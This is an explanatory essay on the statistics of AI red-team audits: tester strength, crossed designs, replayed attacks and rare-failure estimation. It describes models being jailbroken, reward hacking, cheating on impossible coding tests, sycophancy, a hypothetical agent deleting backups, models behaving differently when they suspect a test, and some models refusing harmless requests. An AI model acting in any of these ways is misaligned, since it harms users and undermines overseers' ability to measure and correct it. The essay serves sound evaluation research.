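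They applied the model to a certification exam in which 15 examiners marked 287 laboratory technicians on 15 tasks. The examiners were thoroughly trained but still differed in severity, from 0.51 for the harshest to −0.35 for the most lenient. For a candidate of the same ability on a task of the same difficulty, the odds of getting the higher of two adjacent marks were therefore about 2.4 times as high with the most lenient examiner as with the harshest. One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33, but after correction for severity their ability estimates were 0.43 and 0.41. A pass mark of 30 would have failed the first and passed the second, although their estimated abilities were about equal. The difference between the estimates is too small to show that the first candidate was better, because that candidate's estimate has a standard error of 0.27.

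The statistical model can also include a term for the strictness of the audit's judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this so that a target doesn't rank higher just because its judge was lenient. The term corrects for a judge's overall strictness, but not for errors that differ between targets.

### A reference point and overlapping testers

The additive model has no natural zero. If an analyst adds 5 to every tester's strength and subtracts 5 from every target's vulnerability, all the predictions stay the same. The analyst therefore has to fix reference points, for example by setting the average tester strength and the average goal difficulty to zero. Readers need to know these reference points to interpret a vulnerability of −1.

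The testers also have to attack some of the same targets. The original results, 50% for the strong tester on A and 27% for the weak tester on B, would fit equally well if the testers had the same strength and A were easier to break. If a third test shows the strong tester reaching 73% on B, then B is one unit more vulnerable than A, and the strong tester is two units stronger than the weak one. The additive model then predicts 12% for the weak tester on A. This fourth test is worth running because it is the only one of the four that could show the model to be wrong.

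In a crossed design, every tester probes every target on the same goals. Linacre and colleagues didn't need a fully crossed design. Three examiners marked each candidate, with each examiner taking five of the tasks, and the examiners rotated so that marks connected all of them directly or indirectly. They warn against giving one examiner all the marking for one task, because nobody could then tell a hard task from a harsh examiner. An auditor would make the same mistake by assigning all the fraud goals to one tester and all the hacking goals to another.

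Comparing two targets indirectly is less precise than comparing them directly. If one tester probes A and B and another probes B and C, comparing A with C uses four success rates instead of two. If all four are equally precise, the standard error is about 1.4 times that of a direct comparison. The indirect comparison also assumes that each tester stays the same while probing both of its targets. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI models marking essays, compared five pairs of judge versions and found that severity changed in every pair, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. An AI tester could change in the same way when its provider updates it, so the auditor should record its version and repeat some earlier tests after an update.

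The analyst should fit the model to results on individual goals, because averaging first can hide most of a difference between targets. Suppose half the goals are three units harder than average and half are three units easier. The strong tester would then reach 50% of goals against A and 55% against B. The log-odds of those averages differ by only 0.2, although the targets are still one unit apart.

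### The capability gap in 600 pairs

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* used a crossed design. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues ran 22 testers on 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. The goals were the first 50 in HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The researchers used up to four attack methods per pair, allowed up to 25 attempts per goal, and kept the best method's success rate. A judge that played no part in the attacks scored the responses.

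The researchers compared these results with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. A tester's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were harder to break. The highest success rate any tester achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest tester's score of about 0.62, and then fell quickly. A single curve accounted for 83% of the variation between targets, after the researchers left out four early Llama models.

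They then fitted a separate curve for each target, based on the capability gap between it and each tester:

gap = logit(tester's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Here b sets the success rate against a target when the tester is equally capable, and k sets how sharply success rises with the capability gap. If k were the same for every target, this would be the additive model, with the tester's strength measured by a benchmark. But k ranged from 0.92 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 2.31 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a better tester made more difference against some targets than others.

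The tester's strength can considerably change how two targets compare. According to the fitted curves, a tester with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.20 would reach about 50% of goals against Vicuna-7B and 32% against Qwen2.5-32B. A tester with a score of 0.60 would reach 93% and 97%. An auditor using the weaker tester would conclude that Vicuna was much easier to break, while one using the stronger tester would see little difference.

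The individual curves fit less well than the overall trend. On average they explained about 60% of the variation in success rates, but the curve for OpenAI's o3, a target more capable than every tester in the study, explained only 29%. Success rates against such targets cover only the lower end of the curve.

The four exceptions, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were much harder to break than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models refuse too readily, even when a request is harmless, and that Llama 3 8B was trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The exceptions show that safety training can make a target much less vulnerable without raising its benchmark score, so an auditor can't infer a new model's vulnerability from its capability. The 83% applies only to models without such unusual protection.

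A general benchmark is also an imperfect measure of a tester's skill. Testers' success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specialised training could make a weak model a much better tester without changing its benchmark score. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports success rates from 12.86% to 90% even among four reasoning models given the same 70 goals and nine targets. A benchmark score can help an auditor choose which testers to try, but the auditor has to run them on the same targets to measure their strength.

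Two further results from the capability-gap study help show which parts of a test affect the score. Changing the judge that gave the tester feedback during the attack left success over 25 attempts nearly the same. A better judge only helped pick the single most promising attempt. When the researchers switched the goals to a second list of requests, every tester succeeded more often, but more capable testers still tended to do better. The curves also became steeper, which a simple difference in goal difficulty wouldn't explain.

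The study also forecasts that human testers will succeed less often as models become more capable. It treats a human as a tester with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and uses a curve with b at −0.79, which implies a 31% success rate when tester and target are equally capable. The median b in the paper's table of individual curves, excluding the four exceptions, is about 1.2, which implies a 77% success rate. The predicted decline is plausible, but its timing is very uncertain.

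### Petri 2.0's two testers and three judges

Anthropic used a smaller crossed design for the Petri 2.0 results in January 2026. Two testers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran all 181 seeds once on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each judged every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Every target had the same testers, seeds and judges, so a generally strong tester or strict judge would not favour one target over another.

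Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on the mix of seeds. Adding seeds that offer no opportunity to misbehave would lower every target's average score but leave the ratios between targets roughly the same.

The 1,086 scores contain less information than 1,086 independent results would, because three judges scored each transcript. If the judges always agreed, there would be only 362 separate results. GPT-5.1 was also both a tester and a judge, so 181 of the scores for each target came from GPT-5.1 judging its own audits.

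Running each seed only once per tester is another limitation. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, points out that with one observation per combination, an effect specific to that combination can't be separated from random error. If a target deceives GPT-5.1 on one seed but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cause might be the particular combination of tester, target and seed, or it might be chance. Repeating a random sample of the seeds would help distinguish the two. The design can still show whether a tester is unusually effective against one target overall, because that comparison averages over all 181 seeds. However, the published charts combine the two testers, so readers can't check whether the targets ranked in the same order under both.

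### How much of the variation comes from the target

The many-facet Rasch model estimates the strength of each tester. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is broader. It estimates how similar the results would be if someone repeated the audit with other testers, goals and judges of the same kind. To do this, it splits the variation in scores into parts due to the targets, the testers, the goals, the judges and combinations of these.

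For ranking targets in a crossed design, the overall differences between testers don't matter, because every target faces the same ones. What matters is the interaction between target and tester, which is large if some testers do unusually well against particular targets. A simplified generalizability coefficient is

G = V(target) / [V(target) + V(target × tester)/nₜ + V(target × goal)/n_g + V(target × judge)/nⱼ + V(rest)/n]

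Each V is a variance. nₜ, n_g and nⱼ are the numbers of testers, goals and judges, and n is the number of conversations per target. A coefficient near 1 means that a new set of testers, goals and judges would give nearly the same differences between targets.

Suppose the variances are 4 for the targets, 4 for target × tester, 40 for target × goal and 200 for the rest, and the judges treat all targets alike. Two testers with 181 goals give a coefficient of 0.59. Doubling the number of goals raises it to only 0.63, while doubling the number of testers raises it to 0.73. Either change brings the total to 724 conversations per target. Once an audit has many goals, adding a tester may therefore help more than adding goals.

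Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found a similar pattern in models' stated preferences. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five prompt formats with five repeats each. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the prompt format. In simulated data with no format effect, the figure was below 36.5% in 95% of runs. Doubling the number of repeats would raise the coefficient from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52.

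The additional formats would have to differ enough to provide new information. Two of Hung's formats asked nearly the same question, and their results had a correlation of 0.99. Two versions of the same AI tester might likewise reveal little more than one would. The study's percentages don't apply to audits, because it measured preferences and used fixed prompts.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to safety tests of five models on four benchmarks, each with four scaffolds (the programs that run a model and manage its work). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variation, so which model looked safest depended heavily on the benchmark. The coefficient was 0.25, but its 95% confidence interval was wide (0 to 0.88) because there were only five models. An auditor with only a few targets can expect similarly imprecise estimates.

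### When the tester changes the comparison

The additive model assumes that every tester ranks the targets in the same order. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater’s Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) notes the same assumption in examinations, where the model expects better students to have a higher chance of passing with any rater, harsh or lenient. If some testers are unusually good or bad against particular targets, the model needs another term for each pair:

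logit(P) = tester strength + target vulnerability + pair effect − goal difficulty

Slater and colleagues ran two testers on the same two targets, so their results can show such an effect. These are the average sycophancy scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, when the testers had no additional material:

| Tester | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.70 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
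| Grok 4.5 | 7.40 | 2.35 | 5.05 |

DeepSeek scored as more sycophantic than Grok with both testers, but the gap was more than twice as large when Grok was the tester. Neither tester was stronger overall, because Grok elicited more sycophancy than GPT-5.6 did from DeepSeek but less from Grok itself. The two gaps differ by 2.7 points, about three times the standard error implied by the paper's confidence intervals, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

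The results for reward hacking are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 gave the two targets almost identical scores, 1.68 and 1.70, while Grok gave DeepSeek 3.85 and itself 4.78. GPT-5.6's scores are close to the minimum of 1, so it may have been too weak at eliciting this behaviour to reveal any difference. The confidence intervals for Grok's two scores overlap.

In one of these pairs, Grok audits its own model. A tester might be unusually good at predicting how a copy of itself will respond, or it might fail to try approaches that it would itself resist. Grok elicited less sycophancy but more reward hacking from itself than GPT-5.6 did, so the results don't suggest that it generally tests itself more leniently. Measuring a family effect properly requires models from at least two developers, each acting as both tester and target. Slater and colleagues didn't use GPT-5.6 as a target because they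 expected high costs and frequent refusals. Petri 2.0 used testers and targets from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its data would allow a first estimate.

A tester's refusals can also look like a pair effect. In audits of harmful compliance, the provider's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 from working as a tester in two of the three conditions, and Slater and colleagues excluded its results for that behaviour. If they had counted the blocked audits as clean, the targets would have looked safer than they were. An auditor should record the tester's refusals separately from the target's.

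Human testers also know some targets better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) says that the company's deep familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison difficult. With only one team, an auditor can't tell whether a target did worse because it is more vulnerable or because the team knew it better. A second team that knows the other target can help. Suppose the team that knows A reaches 60% of goals against A and 40% against B, while the team that knows B reaches 45% against A and 55% against B. Averaged over both teams, the success rates are close, at 52.5% against A and 47.5% against B. Averaging works only if familiarity helps both teams by about the same amount.

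Some apparent pair effects depend on the measurement scale. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) used two models, Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the scenarios and judge the results for one target. With Gemma's scenarios, replacing Gemma with Sonnet as judge lowered the measured presence of the behaviour from 99.5% to 96.0%. With Sonnet's scenarios, it fell from 97.7% to 89.6%, more than twice as many percentage points. If we treat these figures as failure rates and convert them to log-odds, the drop is larger with Gemma's scenarios (2.1) than with Sonnet's (1.6). Near 0% or 100%, a difference in percentage points is poor evidence that two testers or judges work differently.

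If an auditor gave every tester-target pair its own effect, the statistical model would fit perfectly but predict nothing about new pairs. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quantity being measured. An auditor could start by reading the conversations from the pair that fits worst, since the tester may have misinterpreted its instructions or found a weakness that only that target has.

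### Replaying one target's conversations on another

An auditor can search for failures in target A, save the tester's messages and replay them to target B. Both targets then receive the same messages from the tester, but the comparison may still be unfair because the tester adapted only to A.

OpenAI did this in one part of the 2025 exercise, which tested whether models keep to a developer's instructions when a user tries to talk them out of it. Human red-teamers had found messages that worked on specific models, and OpenAI replayed those messages exactly to other models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI says this is expected because the examples had targeted its own models, and that the other models "may have other vulnerabilities not under test". The result is consistent with Claude's good performance on OpenAI's related tests, but alone it is weak evidence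 that Claude was less vulnerable.

A simple case shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose A and B are equally vulnerable, and a tester has ten attempts at each goal, with a 10% chance of success on each attempt. Searching either target separately would succeed on about 65% of the goals. If the tester searches only A and replays the successful conversations on B, and the two targets' weaknesses are unrelated, each replay has a 10% chance of working. B then fails on only 6.5% of the goals and looks ten times as safe as A. If the targets share all their weaknesses, the replays may work equally well on both. The replay result therefore depends on B's similarity to A as well as its vulnerability.

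Rerunning the saved messages on A removes the part of A's disadvantage that comes from luck, but B still has an advantage because the tester wrote the messages in response to A. If B asks a question that A never asked, the next saved message won't answer it, and the conversation may stop making sense.

Including A's replies in the replay keeps the conversation coherent but creates a different bias. The history makes it appear that B has already agreed to help, which could make B more likely to continue. B can therefore look more vulnerable than it would in its own conversation.

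A fairer version is to search both targets with the same tester and budget, then replay each set of conversations on the other target. Suppose conversations found on A work in 25% of replays on B, while those found on B work in 40% of replays on A. This suggests that A is more vulnerable, since both targets were tested on conversations written for the other. The gap may overstate the difference, because conversations that broke B, the more robust target, are probably stronger attacks. Fresh searches by the same tester on both targets are still the better comparison, and replays are most useful for finding weaknesses the targets share.

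### What a small team can do with two testers

A company with three candidate coding agents, two testers and 60 goals can run the full crossed design in 360 searches. Every search should have the same budget and start without memory of the others. The testers should be as different as possible, such as AI models from two developers, or an AI model and a person. If the company can't afford all 360 searches, it could run one tester on every goal for every agent, and the other on a random third of the goals for every agent. Giving each tester its own agents would also save money but make the agents impossible to compare.

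The team can start by converting the six success rates to log-odds and checking whether both testers find similar differences between agents. A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so Panfilov and colleagues counted zero successes as half a success and subtracted half a success from perfect scores. For the final estimates, the team should fit the model to the results for individual goals.

If both testers rank the agents in the same order with similar gaps, the team can report the estimated differences. If the order is the same but the gaps differ greatly, the team should report the order and give each tester's results separately. If the order changes, an average would hide the most important finding, and the team needs to know which tester better resembles the attackers it expects.

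With sixty goals, we can detect only large disagreements between the testers. When success rates are near 50%, the standard error is about 0.37 on the log-odds scale for the difference between two agents, and about 0.52 for the comparison of the two testers' differences. The testers therefore have to disagree by about one unit before we can distinguish the disagreement from chance. For example, one tester would have to find success rates of 50% and 73% while the other found 50% for both agents. Apparent agreement is therefore weak evidence that the additive model holds.

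A team also learns very little from two testers about how much testers vary in general. If testers' strengths follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their spread runs from about half to about 32 times the spread observed between the two. The team should therefore limit its conclusions to the testers it used. Slater and colleagues suggest trying several testers in a pilot study, and a small team can do this with a few goals before committing its budget. If the two testers disagree about a pair of agents in the full study, running a third tester on just that pair will probably be more informative than running more goals with the first two.

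## Estimating how often an elicited failure would occur in use

Even if both testers agree on which coding agent is easiest to break, the company doesn't know how many customers will lose their backups, because the testers chose conversations likely to cause a failure. An auditor can correct for this only with information that most audits don't collect.

Suppose the agent is most likely to delete backups when a customer's disk is nearly full. The tester learns this and uses a nearly full disk in 90% of its conversations, although only 0.1% of real conversations involve one.

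| Situation | Share of test | Share of use | Failure rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk nearly full | 90% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.0011 |
| Everything else | 10% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.99 |

The failure rate in the test is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or 27%. In real use it is 0.001 × 30% + 0.999 × 0.1%, or 0.13%. The test figure is about 200 times too high as an estimate of the rate customers would see, even if the judge made no mistakes.

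Importance weighting makes this correction one conversation at a time. Write t(s) for the probability of situation s in the test and u(s) for its probability in use. Each conversation gets the weight in the last column of the table:

w(s) = u(s) / t(s)

Let yᵢ be 1 if the agent fails in conversation i and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n conversations is then

rate in use ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ w(sᵢ) × yᵢ

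This estimate is right on average, but one audit can be far off. Out of 1,000 test conversations, only 100 take place without a full disk. In about 90% of such audits, the agent would not fail in any of those 100, and the estimated rate would be 0.03%. In most of the others, it would fail once, which counts as ten failures, and the estimate would be about 1%. The standard error is nearly three times that of a random sample of 1,000 real conversations, because most real failures happen in ordinary situations, which the tester rarely tested. Oversampling works better when failures in ordinary situations are very rare. If the agent failed in only one in a million ordinary conversations, the same test would have about a fifth of the standard error of a random sample.

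### What a free-form audit leaves unknown

In a free-form audit, t(s) is the probability that the tester would produce the conversation s. If the tester is a model with downloadable weights, an auditor can calculate t(s) by multiplying the probabilities of the tester's messages. Many providers of commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and a human tester doesn't know them. The auditor also needs u(s), the probability that a customer would have written the same messages, but few auditors have the logs or a good enough statistical model of customers to estimate it.

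Long conversations make the weights extreme. If a customer is a tenth as likely as the tester to send each message, a conversation with 20 messages has a weight of 10⁻²⁰. One conversation that happens to look ordinary can then outweigh all the others.

Weighting also can't account for situations the tester never tries, such as the long spreadsheets in the earlier example. Finally, weighting works only if the agent fails as often in a test conversation as it would in the same conversation with a customer.

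Grouping conversations into broad situations, as in the table, makes the probabilities easier to estimate. But a tester that has searched for the most damaging wording may see failures in 30% of its full-disk conversations when customers with full disks would see them in 5%. The auditor should therefore measure the failure rate in each group on ordinary examples. Even without that rate, an auditor who knows that full-disk conversations make up at most 0.1% of use can conclude that full-disk failures affect at most 0.1% of conversations. This bound applies only to one known problem, not to the agent's total failure rate.

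### Adaptive searches that keep track of probability

Engineers have long used adaptive searches to study rare accidents. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, runs the system in a simulator where every disturbance, such as sensor noise or a pilot's manoeuvre, has a known probability. A search program chooses the disturbances step by step. It earns a reward for causing a collision and pays a penalty for unlikely disturbances, so it learns to look for the most likely path to an accident. The score for a path includes

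Σₜ log P(disturbance t | state at time t)

The engineers get a sequence of events that ends in an accident, and a measure of how likely that sequence was. They can use this measure to decide which accidents deserve attention first, but it doesn't give the total accident rate, because many other sequences may also end in a collision. To do the same for a chatbot, an auditor would need a model of what customers are likely to write at each turn.

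Another engineering method, subset simulation, does estimate the total. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, each more severe than the last:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(failure | last level)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied it to responses that run on for far too long or repeat themselves. Suppose we want the probability that a random prompt produces an extremely long response:

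1. Draw 100 prompts from a fixed distribution and keep the ten with the longest responses. The shortest of those ten sets the first cutoff.
2. Make small random changes to the survivors until there are 100 prompts again. Accept changes only at rates that respect the original distribution, and reject any whose response falls below the cutoff.
3. Repeat until some of the responses reach the target length.
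4. Multiply the shares together.

If the search passes three cutoffs and 30 of the last 100 responses reach the target length, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. This estimate takes about 400 responses, whereas random sampling would need about 3,300 on average to find one example. Eshra and colleagues used the method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 responses per estimate.

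Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, so the probabilities don't describe what customers would experience. They acknowledge this, and found that the results varied substantially with the prompt distribution. The method also needs a graded measure of severity. Response length provides one, but an agent may give no sign that it is getting closer to deleting a backup.

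*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and periodically shifts sampling towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. In weighted ensemble methods generally, copies of a partial response share its probability weight, so if the weight is 1%, each of ten copies carries 0.1%. Petri's tester also returns to promising points in a conversation, but it doesn't keep these weights, so nobody can convert its branches into a rate.

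### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

Researchers can also apply importance weighting to the target's responses to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples responses from a less safe "proposal model", which produces harmful ones more often. It weights each response by the target's probability of writing it divided by the proposal model's. According to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a forum post on a related method, the proposal-model approach takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the target repeatedly.

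The post's method mixes the target with an unsafe model in varying proportions and extrapolates back to the target alone. It cut the number of responses needed for Qwen 3 4B by a factor of 30. A reader objected that the two models may fail in different ways. If the unsafe model's most common insult is "numbskull" and the target's is "buffoon", adding more of the unsafe model makes only "numbskull" more common, and the extrapolation misses the insults the target would use.

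In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this kind of mismatch is. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 real prompts with a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which gave them genuine examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. They then tested methods of producing the same behaviours with less compute, but none both used little compute and stayed faithful to the genuine examples. Special system prompts soon stopped improving. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples did better, but only after about a million model runs, most of them to find the examples.

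In one task, the behaviour was swearing while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged", which the model did about once in 18,000 responses. Xun and colleagues measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was about 25 for the best way of choosing a system prompt. As a rule of thumb, importance weighting needs about e^D examples at a divergence of D, or tens of billions in this case. Asking the original model 18,000 times per example would take far fewer runs. Fine-tuning reduced the divergence to about 3, which requires roughly 20 examples, but took 3.7 million model runs to set up. A tester that readily produces a failure may therefore be of little use for estimating how often the target fails by itself.

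### Propensity bounds

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, proposed a more cautious calculation in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). Its propensity bound, or PRBO, gives a minimum for how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a description written in ordinary language. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) restates the score for a prompt x and a response y:

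score = λ × S(x, y) + log P_target(y | x) − log P_proposal(y | x)

The calculation works as follows:

1. An AI tester writes a prompt.
2. A proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily writes a response.
3. A judge gives the response a score, S, for how well it fits the description. The constant λ sets how much this counts.
4. The program calculates how likely the target was to write the same response, compared with the proposal model.

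In the simplest case, the proposal model's response is always a failure, and only the last two terms matter. Suppose half of the proposal model's responses are 1/100 as likely under the target, and the other half are 1/10,000 as likely. Importance weighting averages the two ratios and gives a failure rate of about 0.5%. The propensity bound averages their logarithms, which gives 0.1%. Averaging the logarithms never gives a higher answer than averaging the ratios, so the auditor can say that the target fails on this prompt at least 0.1% of the time, although with a finite sample this bound has a margin of error.

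The tester can also learn from the score before the target has failed. If rewording a prompt raises the ratio from one in a billion to one in a million, the score improves, even though a hundred ordinary responses would probably all be harmless.

Transluce trained testers this way against models with downloadable weights, including Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It reports in its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page that the testers found previously unknown problems, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. But the bound applies to prompts written by a tester trained to bring out the behaviour, and users may almost never send such prompts, even ones that look ordinary.

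*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes Transluce's later catalogue of odd behaviour, which has the same gap. It covers more than 1,300 patterns in six models. The researchers sampled many new responses for each pattern to estimate how often the behaviour appears, and the rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English whether to throw someone off an overcrowded lifeboat. A developer can use the catalogue to see how often that prompt causes the switch, but would also need to know how many users send prompts like it to estimate how many will get an unexpected answer in Russian.

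### Forecasting from the worst queries in a sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with a sample of queries instead of a search. They assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as real use and differs mainly in scale. A test might have 1,000 queries and a deployed model might get billions.

Their method relies on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. The forecast has four steps:

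1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the sample.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

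The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as the highest flood in a century. The line implies that the logarithm of the largest probability shrinks by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10^−4.5 for 10,000 queries and 10^−3.4, or about 0.04%, for 100,000.

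Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Using two Claude models and their base versions, they predicted the value for the worst of up to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

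Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The researchers mostly measured the chance of one exact sentence, so many of the probabilities were tiny, and even large relative errors made little absolute difference. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten.

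They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, using the same formula as for repeated attempts with different probabilities. This chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 86%.

An auditor can't apply this method to prompts from an adaptive search. The forecast treats the ten worst of 1,000 queries as typical of the worst 1% in use. If a tester has refined those ten to elicit the failure, customers might send prompts that bad only once in a billion conversations, and the forecast would be much too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using an adaptive method to measure each query's elicitation probability more precisely. The queries would still have to come from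 a representative sample.

### Starting from real conversations

A developer with logs can avoid much of this trouble by taking test situations from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew random conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those they measured after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

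For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which came from real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. This is especially relevant to auditors because prompts that are good at exposing failures can be poor at predicting whether failures will become more common.

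The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and fewer to changes in what users asked.

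Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

Random samples of conversations still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, which is importance weighting with known probabilities. The coding company could do this with its own logs. Suppose it searches a million past conversations and finds 1,000 with a nearly full disk. It can have the agent continue all 1,000 in a sandbox, along with 9,000 chosen at random from the rest. If the agent fails in 300 of the first group and nine of the second, the estimated rate is again 0.13%, now with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. The company learned to look for full disks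 from the adaptive audit, and it gets the probabilities from its logs. Since this replays only the next step, the company would still miss failures that need many further turns with a customer.

### When the target notices the test

Weighting cannot correct for a target that behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Suppose the agent deletes backups in 30% of the full-disk conversations it believes are real and in 5% of those it believes are tests. If a tester uses plain scenarios and the agent suspects a test in 10% of conversations, the measured rate will be 27.5%. If another tester sets up elaborate crises and the agent suspects a test in 80%, the measured rate will be 10%. The second tester may be better at finding pressure that works on an unsuspecting agent, but it measures a lower rate because its conversations are more conspicuous. The measured rate can also be too high if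 the target takes a scenario for fiction and plays along.

Ordinary tests are easy to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The target reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In the simulated deployments, all measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

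In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make audits harder to recognize as tests. Besides using the classifier that filters out the tester's implausible moves, researchers rewrote the seeds to add specific names and places, remove language that implied nobody was watching, and make chances to misbehave less obvious. Across Claude models, the median relative drop in voiced test awareness was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. With a 47.3% drop, a model that voiced suspicion in 40% of audits would do so in about 21%. Anthropic expects unvoiced awareness to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

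As a side effect of the changes, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative, especially with both changes in place. Researchers who read the transcripts thought the likely reason was that some targets had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among more mundane material. A lower score could therefore mean that a target had overlooked the evidence of wrongdoing. An auditor can check this by recording whether the target opened the relevant file. If 40 of 100 targets open it and 10 of those act on it, the rate is 10% overall but 25% among those that opened it.

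Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by showing an AI judge an audit transcript and a real one and asking which was real, rather than by relying on the target's statements. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. For each version of the tester, they ran 50 audits to see whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on coding tasks with an impossible test, ten on each of five tasks. When the tester had to invent everything, the win rate was 4.6%. Giving it real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised this to 32.8%.

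The rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This is weak evidence that unrealistic details hadn't been hiding bad behaviour. With 50 audits in each group and rates near 50%, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would stand out from chance. At 32.8%, the audits were also still recognizable, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might misbehave only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

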